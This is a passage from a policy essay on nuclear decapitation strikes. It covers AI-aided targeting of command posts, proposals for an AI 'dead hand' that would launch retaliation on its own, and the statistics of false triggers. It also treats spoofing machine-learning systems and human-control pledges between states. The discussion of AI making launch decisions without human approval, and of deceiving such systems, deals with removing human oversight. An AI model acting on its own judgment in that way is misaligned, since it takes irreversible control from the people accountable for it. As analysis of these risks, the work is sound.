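Khamenei was unusually exposed. He had two bunkers, and a person familiar with the operation said Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either. Four weeks later, senior Israeli officials still could not explain why he and his advisers had gathered above ground while an American fleet waited offshore. Israeli and American planners had expected him to be much harder to find once the war began.

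Israel had also spent years breaking into Iranian networks. North Korea would be harder to penetrate because it restricts internet access and watches foreign visitors closely, as IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* points out. An AI system would therefore have less data about North Korea to search for patterns.

The largest difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. The attackers could miss Mojtaba Khamenei or an intelligence chief and try again the following week. They expected conventional missile retaliation and had defences against it. An attacker facing a nuclear state might not get a second attempt, because one surviving official with authority and a working radio could order a nuclear strike.

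In other respects the case should worry nuclear states. Iranian leaders had ample warning, because Israel had killed many of their commanders in June 2025. They restricted their security guards' phone use, but Israeli officials said this hindered Israel only temporarily, since guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. Israel also broke into databases listing the leaders' fallback headquarters. A state that keeps a list of its reserve command posts on a vulnerable network may be showing its enemy where to strike.

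### Why better targeting rewards spreading authority

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has five reserve command posts, any of which could order retaliation, and that an attacker destroys each with probability 0.8. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If better targeting raises the probability for each post to 0.95, the chance of losing all five rises to 77 per cent.

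To get back to 33 per cent, the state needs about 22 posts, since 0.95²² is about 0.32. It needs so many because each post's chance of survival has fallen from one in five to one in twenty.

| Chance of destroying each post | Chance that all five are lost | Posts needed to return to 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 95% | about 111 |

A command post helps only if someone there is authorised to order retaliation. Few governments could afford 17 more hardened bunkers, but most could give 17 more officers a radio, codes and instructions. Spreading authority is therefore the cheapest way to offset better targeting. But if every post has the same small risk of issuing a mistaken or unauthorised order, going from five posts to 22 makes the total risk about 4.4 times as high.

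#### When the posts fail together

Real command posts are not independent. They may run the same software or rely on the same relay station, and one informant may know where they all are. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared weakness disables every post at once, and that otherwise each post has a 0.95 probability of being lost. With 22 posts, the chance of losing them all is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 46 per cent. The state would need 36 posts to return to the original 33 per cent, and no number of posts could reduce the risk below 20 per cent. If the chance of a shared failure were 40 per cent, no number of posts could bring the risk back to 33 per cent.

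AI may help an attacker more by finding weaknesses that command posts share than by improving its aim at individual posts. Having many posts may not protect the defending state if the attacker can identify one essential relay in the network or a software flaw present in every post. The state can respond by using different equipment at different posts, but this is expensive and makes the posts harder to run. It can also rely on people who don't need the network because they already have their instructions, as British submarine commanders do.

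### What the attacker would still have to overcome

Some command posts would survive even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. Lalwani mentions bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The curvature of the Earth can hide airborne posts from surveillance radar. But an attacker might still cut off a deep bunker's communications, and poorer states have fewer such posts. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, bombers and submarines.

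Deceiving an attacker costs less than building underground command posts. Suppose five real command vehicles move among fifteen identical decoys, and the attacker has enough weapons for ten of the twenty. If it chooses at random, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of aiming at all five real ones. AI would raise that chance if it could tell the real vehicles from the decoys. But Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that AI could also help the defender design better deceptions. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, adds that machine-learning systems are brittle and that an adversary can manipulate them into critical errors.

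An attacker that destroys every command post on land may still face a missile submarine with up to 200 warheads, whose commander has instructions for that situation. AI could combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to look for submarines, but they are very quiet and sound travels unpredictably in the sea. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that these submarines will probably remain reliable for at least twenty years. Pimpale disagrees and expects dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to expose them and underwater drones to track them.

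Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own networks. An attacker can't test its malware on the real command system without risking discovery, and a discovered intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker must instead test it on a model of a network that the other side tries hard to keep secret.

This matters because the attacker needs to be nearly certain. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all five posts in the earlier example, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. To be 95 per cent confident of that figure from trials alone, it would have to run about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure. No attacker could do that against a real command system. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

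There is disagreement about how sure of success an attacker must be. Many academic theorists hold that an attack has failed if a tenth of the enemy's arsenal gets through. American policy has long reflected a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway might accept much worse odds than 99 per cent, because it would be comparing a strike on the enemy's command system with waiting to be hit, not with peace.

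#### Can defenders adapt in time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to find countermeasures, many as simple as netting over roads, but this assumes the defender has time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade and that the first of a new class of missile submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. If AI speeds up weapons research enough, a defender on that schedule could fall behind. Decoys and new radio procedures take less time, so command posts may be quicker to protect than submarines or warheads.

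The defender also has to notice the threat. It can see new satellites go up, but it can't easily tell when an enemy has become much better at analyzing the data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such a hidden improvement could give the attacker a real but temporary advantage.

### When a feared capability matters as much as a real one

Leaders must choose their arrangements for retaliation without knowing how good the enemy's targeting is, so their choice depends on what they believe about the enemy's weapons rather than on what those weapons can do. In the command-post example, a government that believes the probability of losing each post is 0.95 will want 22 posts. If the true figure is 0.8, five would have been enough to keep the chance of losing them all at 33 per cent. The other 17 cut that chance to under 1 per cent, but they also add a risk of mistaken launch that the government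 accepted only because it overestimated the threat.

An attacker can overestimate its chance of destroying every command post. If its AI system estimates a 0.99 probability of destroying each of five posts, the attacker will expect to destroy all five about 95 per cent of the time. If the true probability is 0.8, it would succeed only about a third of the time. Deterrence depends partly on the attacker doubting that a strike would work, so a system that overstates its accuracy could be more dangerous than one known to be inaccurate.

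Several recent works expect fear alone to change how states behave. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, argue that a state that thinks it is falling behind in AI may automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Pimpale expects larger arsenals and shorter decision times before anyone finishes building the systems he describes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states would take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Winter-Levy thinks one likely response is to delegate launch authority to lower levels, which would make accidents more likely.

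A government would struggle to reassure another state that it cannot find that state's leaders, because proving this would reveal what its intelligence services can see. Its past campaigns may also make the reassurance less believable. The United States, for example, has opened almost every major campaign since 1991 with attacks on communications and leadership. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-guided attacks on nuclear-related infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation, and cites an Indian attack on such infrastructure during the 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not always lead to escalation.

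These are predictions, and none of these works identifies a government that has given up control over launches because of AI. The nearest evidence comes from the Chinese military researchers described earlier, who worry that American AI could find China's missiles. That fear could lead China to launch on warning or hide its missiles better rather than delegate launch authority.

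## Would AI lead threatened states to automate retaliation?

AI gives threatened states new ways to automate retaliation, but most nuclear states have safer ways to ensure they can respond if an attack kills their leaders. The temptation to automate is probably strongest for a state that has no missile submarines at sea and whose ruler distrusts his officers. There is no public evidence that any government has given an AI system the power to launch nuclear weapons. The public record consists of a proposal for an American system, survey experiments on British politicians and voters, and loosely worded promises to keep humans in control.

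### Fixed rules and learned judgments

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) distinguish two ways to automate nuclear forces. Programmers can write the rules, as the Soviet designers of Perimeter did, or they can use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in training data and works without explicit instructions. When the rules are written, engineers can read them, test each sensor and list most of the things that would trigger the system.

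A learned system would instead estimate how likely it is that an attack has happened and that the leaders are dead, from evidence that might include radio traffic, satellite images, news broadcasts and the movements of the leader's guards. This could matter most to a state like North Korea, which fears a conventional attack on its leader. Explosion sensors alone could not identify a conventional hit on Kim Jong Un's bunker, but software with access to guards' messages and hospital calls might. AI could therefore remove one technical obstacle to automated retaliation in the states most worried about decapitation.

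But nobody could list in advance everything that would make such a system fire. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that machine-learning systems are especially opaque, which could lead to errors that are less likely under written rules. A state could limit the danger by combining the two methods, with software that estimates whether the leaders are alive and a rule that the system can't fire until sensors confirm a nuclear explosion. However, that rule would make the system useless against a conventional decapitation strike.

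### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal to automate retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could approach unseen and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

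Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies:

- The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more of them would survive a first strike. But many Americans would die before it responded, and its leaders might be among them.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, which they called "antithetical to American values".
- It could station missiles near Russia and China to put their leaders under the same time pressure, in the hope of forcing arms control talks. One country could defeat this plan by refusing to take part.

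Under their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose a response from the approved list and order it. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter because the system would base its choice on its own assessment of the attack.

The proposed system would also act earlier than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. To make up for short warning, it would have to act while the missiles were still in flight. That makes it closer to automated launch on warning than to a dead hand, and a false radar track could set it off.

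Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to automation than their article's title suggested. They wrote that AI's failures "are numerous", and that their main concern was the shrinking time for a decision, whichever remedy the government chose. Field (2019) nevertheless summarised their solution in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to critics, Lowther (2019) said that they had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject. But the two men later restated the case, writing in the title of another article that America needed a dead hand "more than ever". In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the purpose as deterring nuclear attacks on Washington.

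O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that warning time had collapsed. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched by a missile, is slower over long distances than an ordinary missile warhead, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but dozens of Soviet submarines might have done the same in the Cold War. These points are persuasive for the weapons O'Brien discusses, but they do not cover the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile that Lowther and McGiffin said was still in development.

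O'Brien's better answer to that missile is that the United States doesn't have to respond within six minutes. It always has missile submarines at sea, and it could give their commanders letters of last resort, as Britain does. It could also restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. A podcast discussion, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, likewise concludes that the United States does not need an automated chain of command, though it argues that Russia does. The case for automation is stronger for a state whose weapons are all on land and within a few minutes' flight of its enemy. Such a state is also likely to have fewer sensors and less money for testing.

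### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

Another argument for automation concerns the will to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a leader could commit to retaliating in a similar way by giving a launch decision to a computer, which has no stake in its own survival.

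They tested this idea on British citizens and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

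| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person saw | One version | One version, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Significantly higher if automated | About 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower if automated | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower if automated |
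| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

The milder wording did not say that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the first public study, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported using force, so automating the threat was far from guaranteed to make it work for Russia.

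The MPs' answers are harder to interpret, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from an automated threat. The study did not test either explanation, and 117 people's answers about a hypothetical war are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one.

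An automated nuclear threat did not make the public significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending than an ordinary nuclear threat did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft, reports that automated threats did have these effects when compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. The explicit nuclear threat, rather than its automation, probably caused most of the reaction.

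#### What the experiment means for decapitation

The experiment was about coercion. In its scenario, Putin was alive, able to give orders and threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and respondents judged whether he would carry out such a dangerous threat. After a decapitation strike, the main doubt is whether anyone can still order retaliation. Nobody asked the MPs whether they would support killing a foreign leader, or whether a dead-hand system would change their minds.

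The results may still be relevant to a state whose enemy expects a successor to hold fire if the leader is killed. Kim's successor, for example, might prefer survival to revenge. A machine would not face that choice, so automating retaliation could make the threat more believable in the way Schwartz and Horowitz describe. They suggest that leaders without a secure ability to retaliate might adopt automation to deter decapitation, but leave the question for future research.

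Their design also assumes that the target believes the system exists. A real government would have to convince its enemy by testing or announcing the system, and either step would help the enemy look for ways to defeat it. Automation also did not change the MPs' estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use. This is a further reason for caution, because an attacker planning a decapitation strike would care most about the chance of retaliation.

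### How many triggers would be real?

A very accurate automatic retaliation system could still be wrong about half the times it fired. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a state switches on such a system in a crisis that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a real decapitation strike. The system detects 99 per cent of real strikes. If there is no strike, it misfires 0.1 per cent of the time.

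A million such crises would include 1,000 real strikes, and the system would detect 990 of them. In the other 999,000 crises, it would misfire 999 times. Only about half of its triggers would respond to a real strike, because crises without a strike are far more common than crises with one.

Now suppose a person has to approve each launch and stops 90 per cent of the false triggers, but also 10 per cent of the real ones. That leaves 891 real triggers and about 100 false ones, so about 90 per cent are real, but the state fails to retaliate after 109 of the 1,000 strikes instead of 10. An attacker would still face an 89 per cent chance of retaliation, which should deter almost anyone whom 99 per cent would deter.

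| Arrangement | Correct launches per million crises | Mistaken launches | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Person with good independent information stops 90% of false triggers and 10% of true ones | 891 | 100 | 90% |
| Person who mostly trusts the machine stops 30% of false triggers and 2% of true ones | 970 | 699 | 58% |
| Person who cannot tell them apart stops 10% of each | 891 | 899 | 50% |
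| Machine alone, with a tenth as many misfires | 990 | 100 | 91% |

These results depend heavily on how likely an attack is. If the chance of a strike is 1 in 10,000, only 9 per cent of the machine's triggers are real, and even the well-informed person raises that to only 47 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 100, 91 per cent of the machine's triggers are real even without a person checking them. A government that overestimates the chance of an attack will therefore trust its machine too much.

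The last row of the table is the strongest case for automation. A machine that misfired a tenth as often would make as few mistaken launches as the machine and the well-informed person together, and it would miss fewer real strikes. AI might make such a machine possible. But the government would have to put the system through about 3,000 realistic crises without a misfire to be 95 per cent confident that the misfire rate was below 0.1 per cent, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it was below 0.01 per cent.

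### Missing data, spoofing and isolated officers

There are no records of nuclear wars from which to train or test such a system. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that the program that mastered the board game Go learned by playing repeatedly, and that nuclear conflict offers no such practice. O'Brien added that a Go program always has the exact position of every piece, whereas a wartime command system would receive ambiguous reports and lose some of its sources.

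Unlike in 2019, general models can now interpret a description of an event unlike anything in their training data, so the lack of past nuclear wars is less of an obstacle to building the system. But without past wars to test it on, it is just as hard to find out how often the system is wrong. Testing it on simulated crises would help, but these would include only the surprises that their designers thought of.

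O'Brien also asks how the system should treat lost data, which raises the always/never dilemma again. If the system treats lost data as a sign of attack, false triggers become more likely, but if it doesn't, it might do nothing after a real strike.

An enemy could also feed the system false evidence. An attacker who had just killed a leader might broadcast a faked speech or keep the leader's telephone active so that the system would classify him as alive. Schwartz and Horowitz raise the opposite danger, that a third party might hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies. Messages and video are easier to fake than the physical event a radiation sensor detects, so a learned system that relies on them is more vulnerable to deception. The misfire rate in the table would no longer be stable under such interference, because someone would be trying to raise it.

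Leaders might cause a false trigger by hiding. The best protection against an enemy who uses AI to track people is to stop using telephones, avoid regular meetings and send the guards elsewhere. A leader who hid this well might look dead to a system that monitors signs of life. The state could give him a secret way to check in, but the system would then react to a failed transmitter as if he had been assassinated.

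A human check helps only if the person has information that the machine lacks. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an officer facing the kind of false warning that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 might trust the computer because of automation bias. An officer in a sealed bunker whose only evidence is the machine's display would have little basis for doubting it. In the table, a person who cannot tell true triggers from false ones prevents some launches but does not make the remaining ones more likely to be correct. A separate radio receiver or a telephone line to another region might therefore improve safety more than a better algorithm would.

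### Could AI reduce the need to delegate?

AI could also make delegation and automation less necessary by helping leaders stay informed and in contact with their forces. According to War on the Rocks, both superpowers built the AI of the time into their warning systems during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who think more accurate and timely warning could give leaders more time to consider a response. A state could also use AI to look for weaknesses in its own command system before an enemy finds them.

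O'Brien, who strongly opposes a dead hand, supports this use of AI and gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the photographs suggested nuclear warheads were there. Software that sorted the material might have linked the photographs in time. The problem has grown since then. In 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5 per cent of the data its sensors collected.

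In the earlier model of a backup, halving the chance that a strike silences the leaders also halved what the backup added to deterrence. A government with better communications would therefore have less reason to accept the risk of a false trigger. AI would have this effect only if it helped the defender's communications more than it helped the attacker disrupt them, which nobody has established.

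But better warning may lead a government to trust its sensors enough to adopt launch on warning, as China seems to be doing. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide, and they may be as prone to automation bias as an officer in a bunker.

AI would also mainly benefit states that already have satellites, radars and several ways of sending an order. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that AI adds less to warning against an enemy with a small arsenal, since there is less data to process. North Korea faces powerful enemies but has few sensors, and AI cannot analyse data that a state cannot collect. Such a state would probably still find it easier to prepare a retaliation order in advance, or delegate the decision to a trusted official, than to build a reliable warning system or a reliable automated retaliation system.

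### What nuclear states have promised about human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The United States and its allies have also promoted voluntary guidelines on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, these recommend, among other things, keeping humans "in the loop" for all nuclear decision-making. North Korea's 2022 law calls for an "automatic" strike, which at least sounds like a commitment to do the opposite.

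The most specific agreement between rivals dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, they agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone there knew, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement.

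Trump and Xi discussed AI again in September 2026 and agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The day after they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is a minister's description of a conversation, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

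Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen, but the three leaders' joint statement did not extend the promise to Russia. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI or the command of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the dialogue has no time frame and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

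#### Would a backup break these promises?

Most of the arrangements states have used to guard against decapitation would be compatible with both the Lima agreement and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks. The table shows how the wording of each applies to four kinds of backup.

| Backup | Lima, 2024: AI must not replace human judgment in a launch | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it: a human takes part in any major operation |
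|---|---|---|
| A general with authority given in advance | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bunker crew that launches after AI reports the leaders dead | Allowed, if the crew can refuse | Allowed |
| A fixed sensor trigger that leaders switch on in a crisis | Probably not covered, because it uses no AI | Unclear |
| A learned system that leaders switch on in a crisis | A breach, unless switching it on counts as the human judgment | Probably a breach, because the system would act autonomously |

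Both promises permit pre-delegation, because a general is a human. They therefore do not reduce the risk that an officer misjudges the situation or acts without good reason. They also allow AI to make the most important finding, that the leaders are dead, and a crew with no other information to turn the keys.

A crisis-activated system is harder to classify. Its defenders could say that a leader exercised human judgment by choosing the targets, setting the conditions and switching the system on. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, for example, the president would approve every response beforehand. Critics could reply that the leader has to decide after seeing evidence of an attack, because nobody can assess a warning that does not yet exist. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the Lima agreement better, but neither government has publicly endorsed that reading.

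States have not agreed on the terms either. Su and colleagues, in a study for SIPRI, found little clarity about national positions or about what governments mean by phrases such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association raises the same problem and adds that there are no mechanisms to hold anyone accountable. Even with agreed definitions, compliance would be difficult to check. A state could show inspectors a command post with a person at the desk, and later install software that acted without that person's approval.

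The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A useful agreement on retaliation after a decapitation strike would have to specify who must decide, and require that person to have evidence from outside the automated system that an attack has occurred. It would also have to cover triggers that use no AI, because the Soviet Union had a design for one in the 1980s.

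## Should states stop threatening each other's leaders and command systems?

Nuclear states would probably be safer if they stopped threatening first strikes on each other's leaders and command systems. A threat to kill leaders in retaliation for a nuclear attack is easier to justify. But the same missiles could carry out either threat, so a frightened government may not believe that a threat is only retaliatory. Treaties could ease some of that fear, but the most practical remedies at present are steps a government can take alone, such as delaying its response and making its communications sturdier.

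### The case for threatening leaders

A threat deters a ruler only if it endangers something he values. Most nuclear threats endanger cities, but a dictator who has let his people starve may care far more about his own survival. The United States and South Korea have warned that any North Korean nuclear attack would end Kim's regime, and 38 North's July 2026 paper still describes that warning as politically significant.

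Threatening leaders also has a moral advantage. Killing the few people who ordered a nuclear attack is easier to justify than killing millions who had no say in it, so an enemy may find the threat easier to believe. This argument works best for conventional missiles, as in South Korea's plans, because a nuclear warhead aimed at a bunker under a capital would also kill the city's people.

If deterrence fails, attacking the enemy's command system might limit the damage, because even delaying the enemy's orders would give other weapons time to destroy its missiles. Press suspects that real war plans focus on the command system for this reason.

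If a government in a crisis thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of suffering a nuclear attack if it waits, waiting is still better in the earlier model, because a strike on a command system without a backup leaves a 40 per cent chance of retaliation. But if the strike also gains enough time to destroy half the enemy's missiles, the expected damage falls to that of a 20 per cent chance of a full attack, and striking first would look safer than waiting.

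A government that refuses to say whether it would attack enemy leaders forces the enemy to prepare for the possibility and avoids revealing how far the enemy can safely go. A promise to spare command posts might also let an invader safely run a conventional war from them. Press credits early strikes on leaders and communications with much of the one-sided success of American campaigns since 1991. Many soldiers could die if such strikes were given up.

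### The case against

A threat to a ruler's life restrains him only while he believes that holding his fire can save him. South Korea's plans weaken this restraint because they allow for an attack on the North's leaders before the North has fired anything.

Even a government that wants to avoid nuclear war could appear to be attacking its enemy's nuclear command. Press points out that the leaders who direct a conventional war may also decide on nuclear use, so killing them could amount to nuclear decapitation "whether intended or not". Some states send conventional and nuclear orders through the same facilities, and intelligence services may mistake one kind of command post for the other. In 2019 Press thought it would be surprising if a major war in Korea did not go nuclear.

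The target can also cancel most of the benefit cheaply with a reliable backup, which raises the chance of retaliation after a strike from 40 to 94 per cent. Even if the strike destroyed half the missiles, the expected damage would equal that of a 47 per cent chance of a full attack. That is worse than the 30 per cent chance the government feared, so it should wait. It would have spent money on a capability it should not use, and its own cities would face the risk that the backup triggers by mistake.

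Ending the war also requires someone on the other side who can order a ceasefire, and the order must reach everyone who can still launch. If ten officers hold launch authority and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and obeying the order, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that all ten stop. Sparing the political leaders, as Presidential Directive 59 allowed, would not help if the attack had destroyed their transmitters.

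Supporters of the threat can reply that a successor may be easier to deal with than a ruler who has just started a nuclear war. That is possible, but in Iran more militant subordinates often replaced the men who were killed, and a new leader may have less control over the armed forces than the old one.

### Which facts would decide?

| Open question | Evidence for keeping the threat | Evidence for dropping it |
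|---|---|---|
| Does the ruler think that restraint will save him? | Private records show that he held back to protect himself | Records show that he expected an attack whatever he did |
| How much retaliation would a strike prevent? | Exercises show that most orders fail and that the backup fails with them | A few surviving officers could still launch most of the force |
| How does the target respond? | It makes concessions or builds bunkers | It hands out launch authority soon after the threat appears |
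| Could the survivors end the war? | Scattered units obey a successor's ceasefire | Some units keep firing after the order to stop |

Governments keep most of this evidence secret, and nobody can run a realistic test of a decapitation strike. The last question is the easiest to study. Records of how quickly Iran's dispersed units obeyed orders to hold fire in 2026 would help, although those units had no nuclear weapons.

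Until better evidence appears, governments should give more weight to the risk of helping to start a nuclear war by threatening an enemy's command system than to the risk of losing a chance to reduce the damage in one by sparing it. This favours keeping the threat to punish nuclear use but giving up the threat to kill leaders pre-emptively. South Korea, for example, could remove leaders from its pre-emptive plans and stop rehearsing strikes on them. Kim would have no proof that Seoul meant it, but he would have fewer reasons to expect an attack at any moment.

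### Limits on missiles with short flight times

The main precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which removed Pershing II missiles from Europe. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. This lengthened the warning of some attacks on Moscow, but a fast attack was still possible because the treaty did not cover missiles on submarines, ships or aircraft.

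The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It said Russia was breaking the treaty and China had never signed it, according to European Security & Defence's *Germany to host US missiles* (2024). Daily Sabah's *Russia ends nuclear missile moratorium, blaming US moves in Europe* notes that Moscow made its own accusations.

Russia then proposed two substitutes, described in Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In 2019 President Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. In December 2021 Russia suggested that neither country should station them abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. Although the second rule applied to both countries, it would have kept American missiles out of Europe while letting Russia aim its own at Berlin or Warsaw. Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025,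 saying that the United States was moving towards deployment in Europe and Asia, TASS reported.

#### Where the missiles are now

The American missile deployment that Russia had most reason to expect in Europe never took place. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that a unit with three kinds of conventional missile would start deploying in Germany in 2026. OSW, a Polish research institute, expected the unit to have eight launchers with 24 missiles in total, eight of them hypersonic (*Enhancing deterrence in Europe*, 2024). According to Liang's *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt* (2026), the Pentagon cancelled the plan in May 2026 after President Trump quarrelled with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. Merz blamed the cancellation on depleted American stocks.

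Germany will instead buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles. In July, Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany* reported that Merz had announced they would be stationed in the country. Hoffmann (2026), in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement*, estimates that €3.4 billion will buy about 400 and that deliveries may continue until 2035.

In late summer the United States also flew to Norway a launcher that can fire Tomahawks. A Norwegian military spokesman said that it stayed for a couple of hours, to show how quickly it could arrive (NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*). Russia's foreign ministry responded that missiles from such launchers could reach Moscow, and warned that the launch sites and their command centres would become targets in a war (Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026)).

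Russia has put its own new missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, says it went on combat duty on 17 December 2025. Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), a compilation of press reports, cites an estimate of up to ten launchers. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis (2025) used satellite images to identify a likely site five kilometres from the Russian border. Lewis thinks the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 km, far enough to reach London and Paris. It could also reach them from western Russia, so removing it from Belarus would barely reduce the danger to British and French leaders.

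#### Yesin's warning

In a November 2018 interview, as the United States prepared to leave the treaty, the retired Russian general Viktor Yesin said that if American missiles came to Europe, "we have no choice but to abandon a retaliatory strike doctrine" and plan to strike first. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates the interview. Yesin had been chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff in the 1990s, but he no longer made policy. Another Russian commentator, Viktor Murakhovskiy, called the suggestion premature because the United States was a long way from putting new nuclear missiles in Europe.

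Yesin said that by the time Perimeter operated, Russia would "have few means remaining". A backup can get the order to retaliate through, but the missiles needed to carry it out may already be destroyed. A government that fears losing both may prefer to strike first, however good its backup is.

#### What a new limit would achieve

A new limit would mostly reassure leaders who live within range, in European capitals as well as in Moscow. It should distinguish between missiles that arrive quickly and missiles that are hard to detect. A Tomahawk, at about 900 km/h, would take roughly two hours to get from Germany to Moscow, but it flies low and might arrive undetected. The American hypersonic missile and the Oreshnik leave leaders only minutes to react. A limit on flight time would cover these two but not the Tomahawk, while a limit on range, like the one in the INF Treaty, would cover all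 three.

NATO would have to give up some of its ability to hit targets deep inside Russia with conventional weapons, and Russia would have to keep the Oreshnik where it could not reach Western Europe. Either side could cheat by hiding mobile launchers or keeping them ready to move. The Norwegian exercise shows that an empty site is weak evidence of compliance if an aircraft can deliver a launcher in hours.

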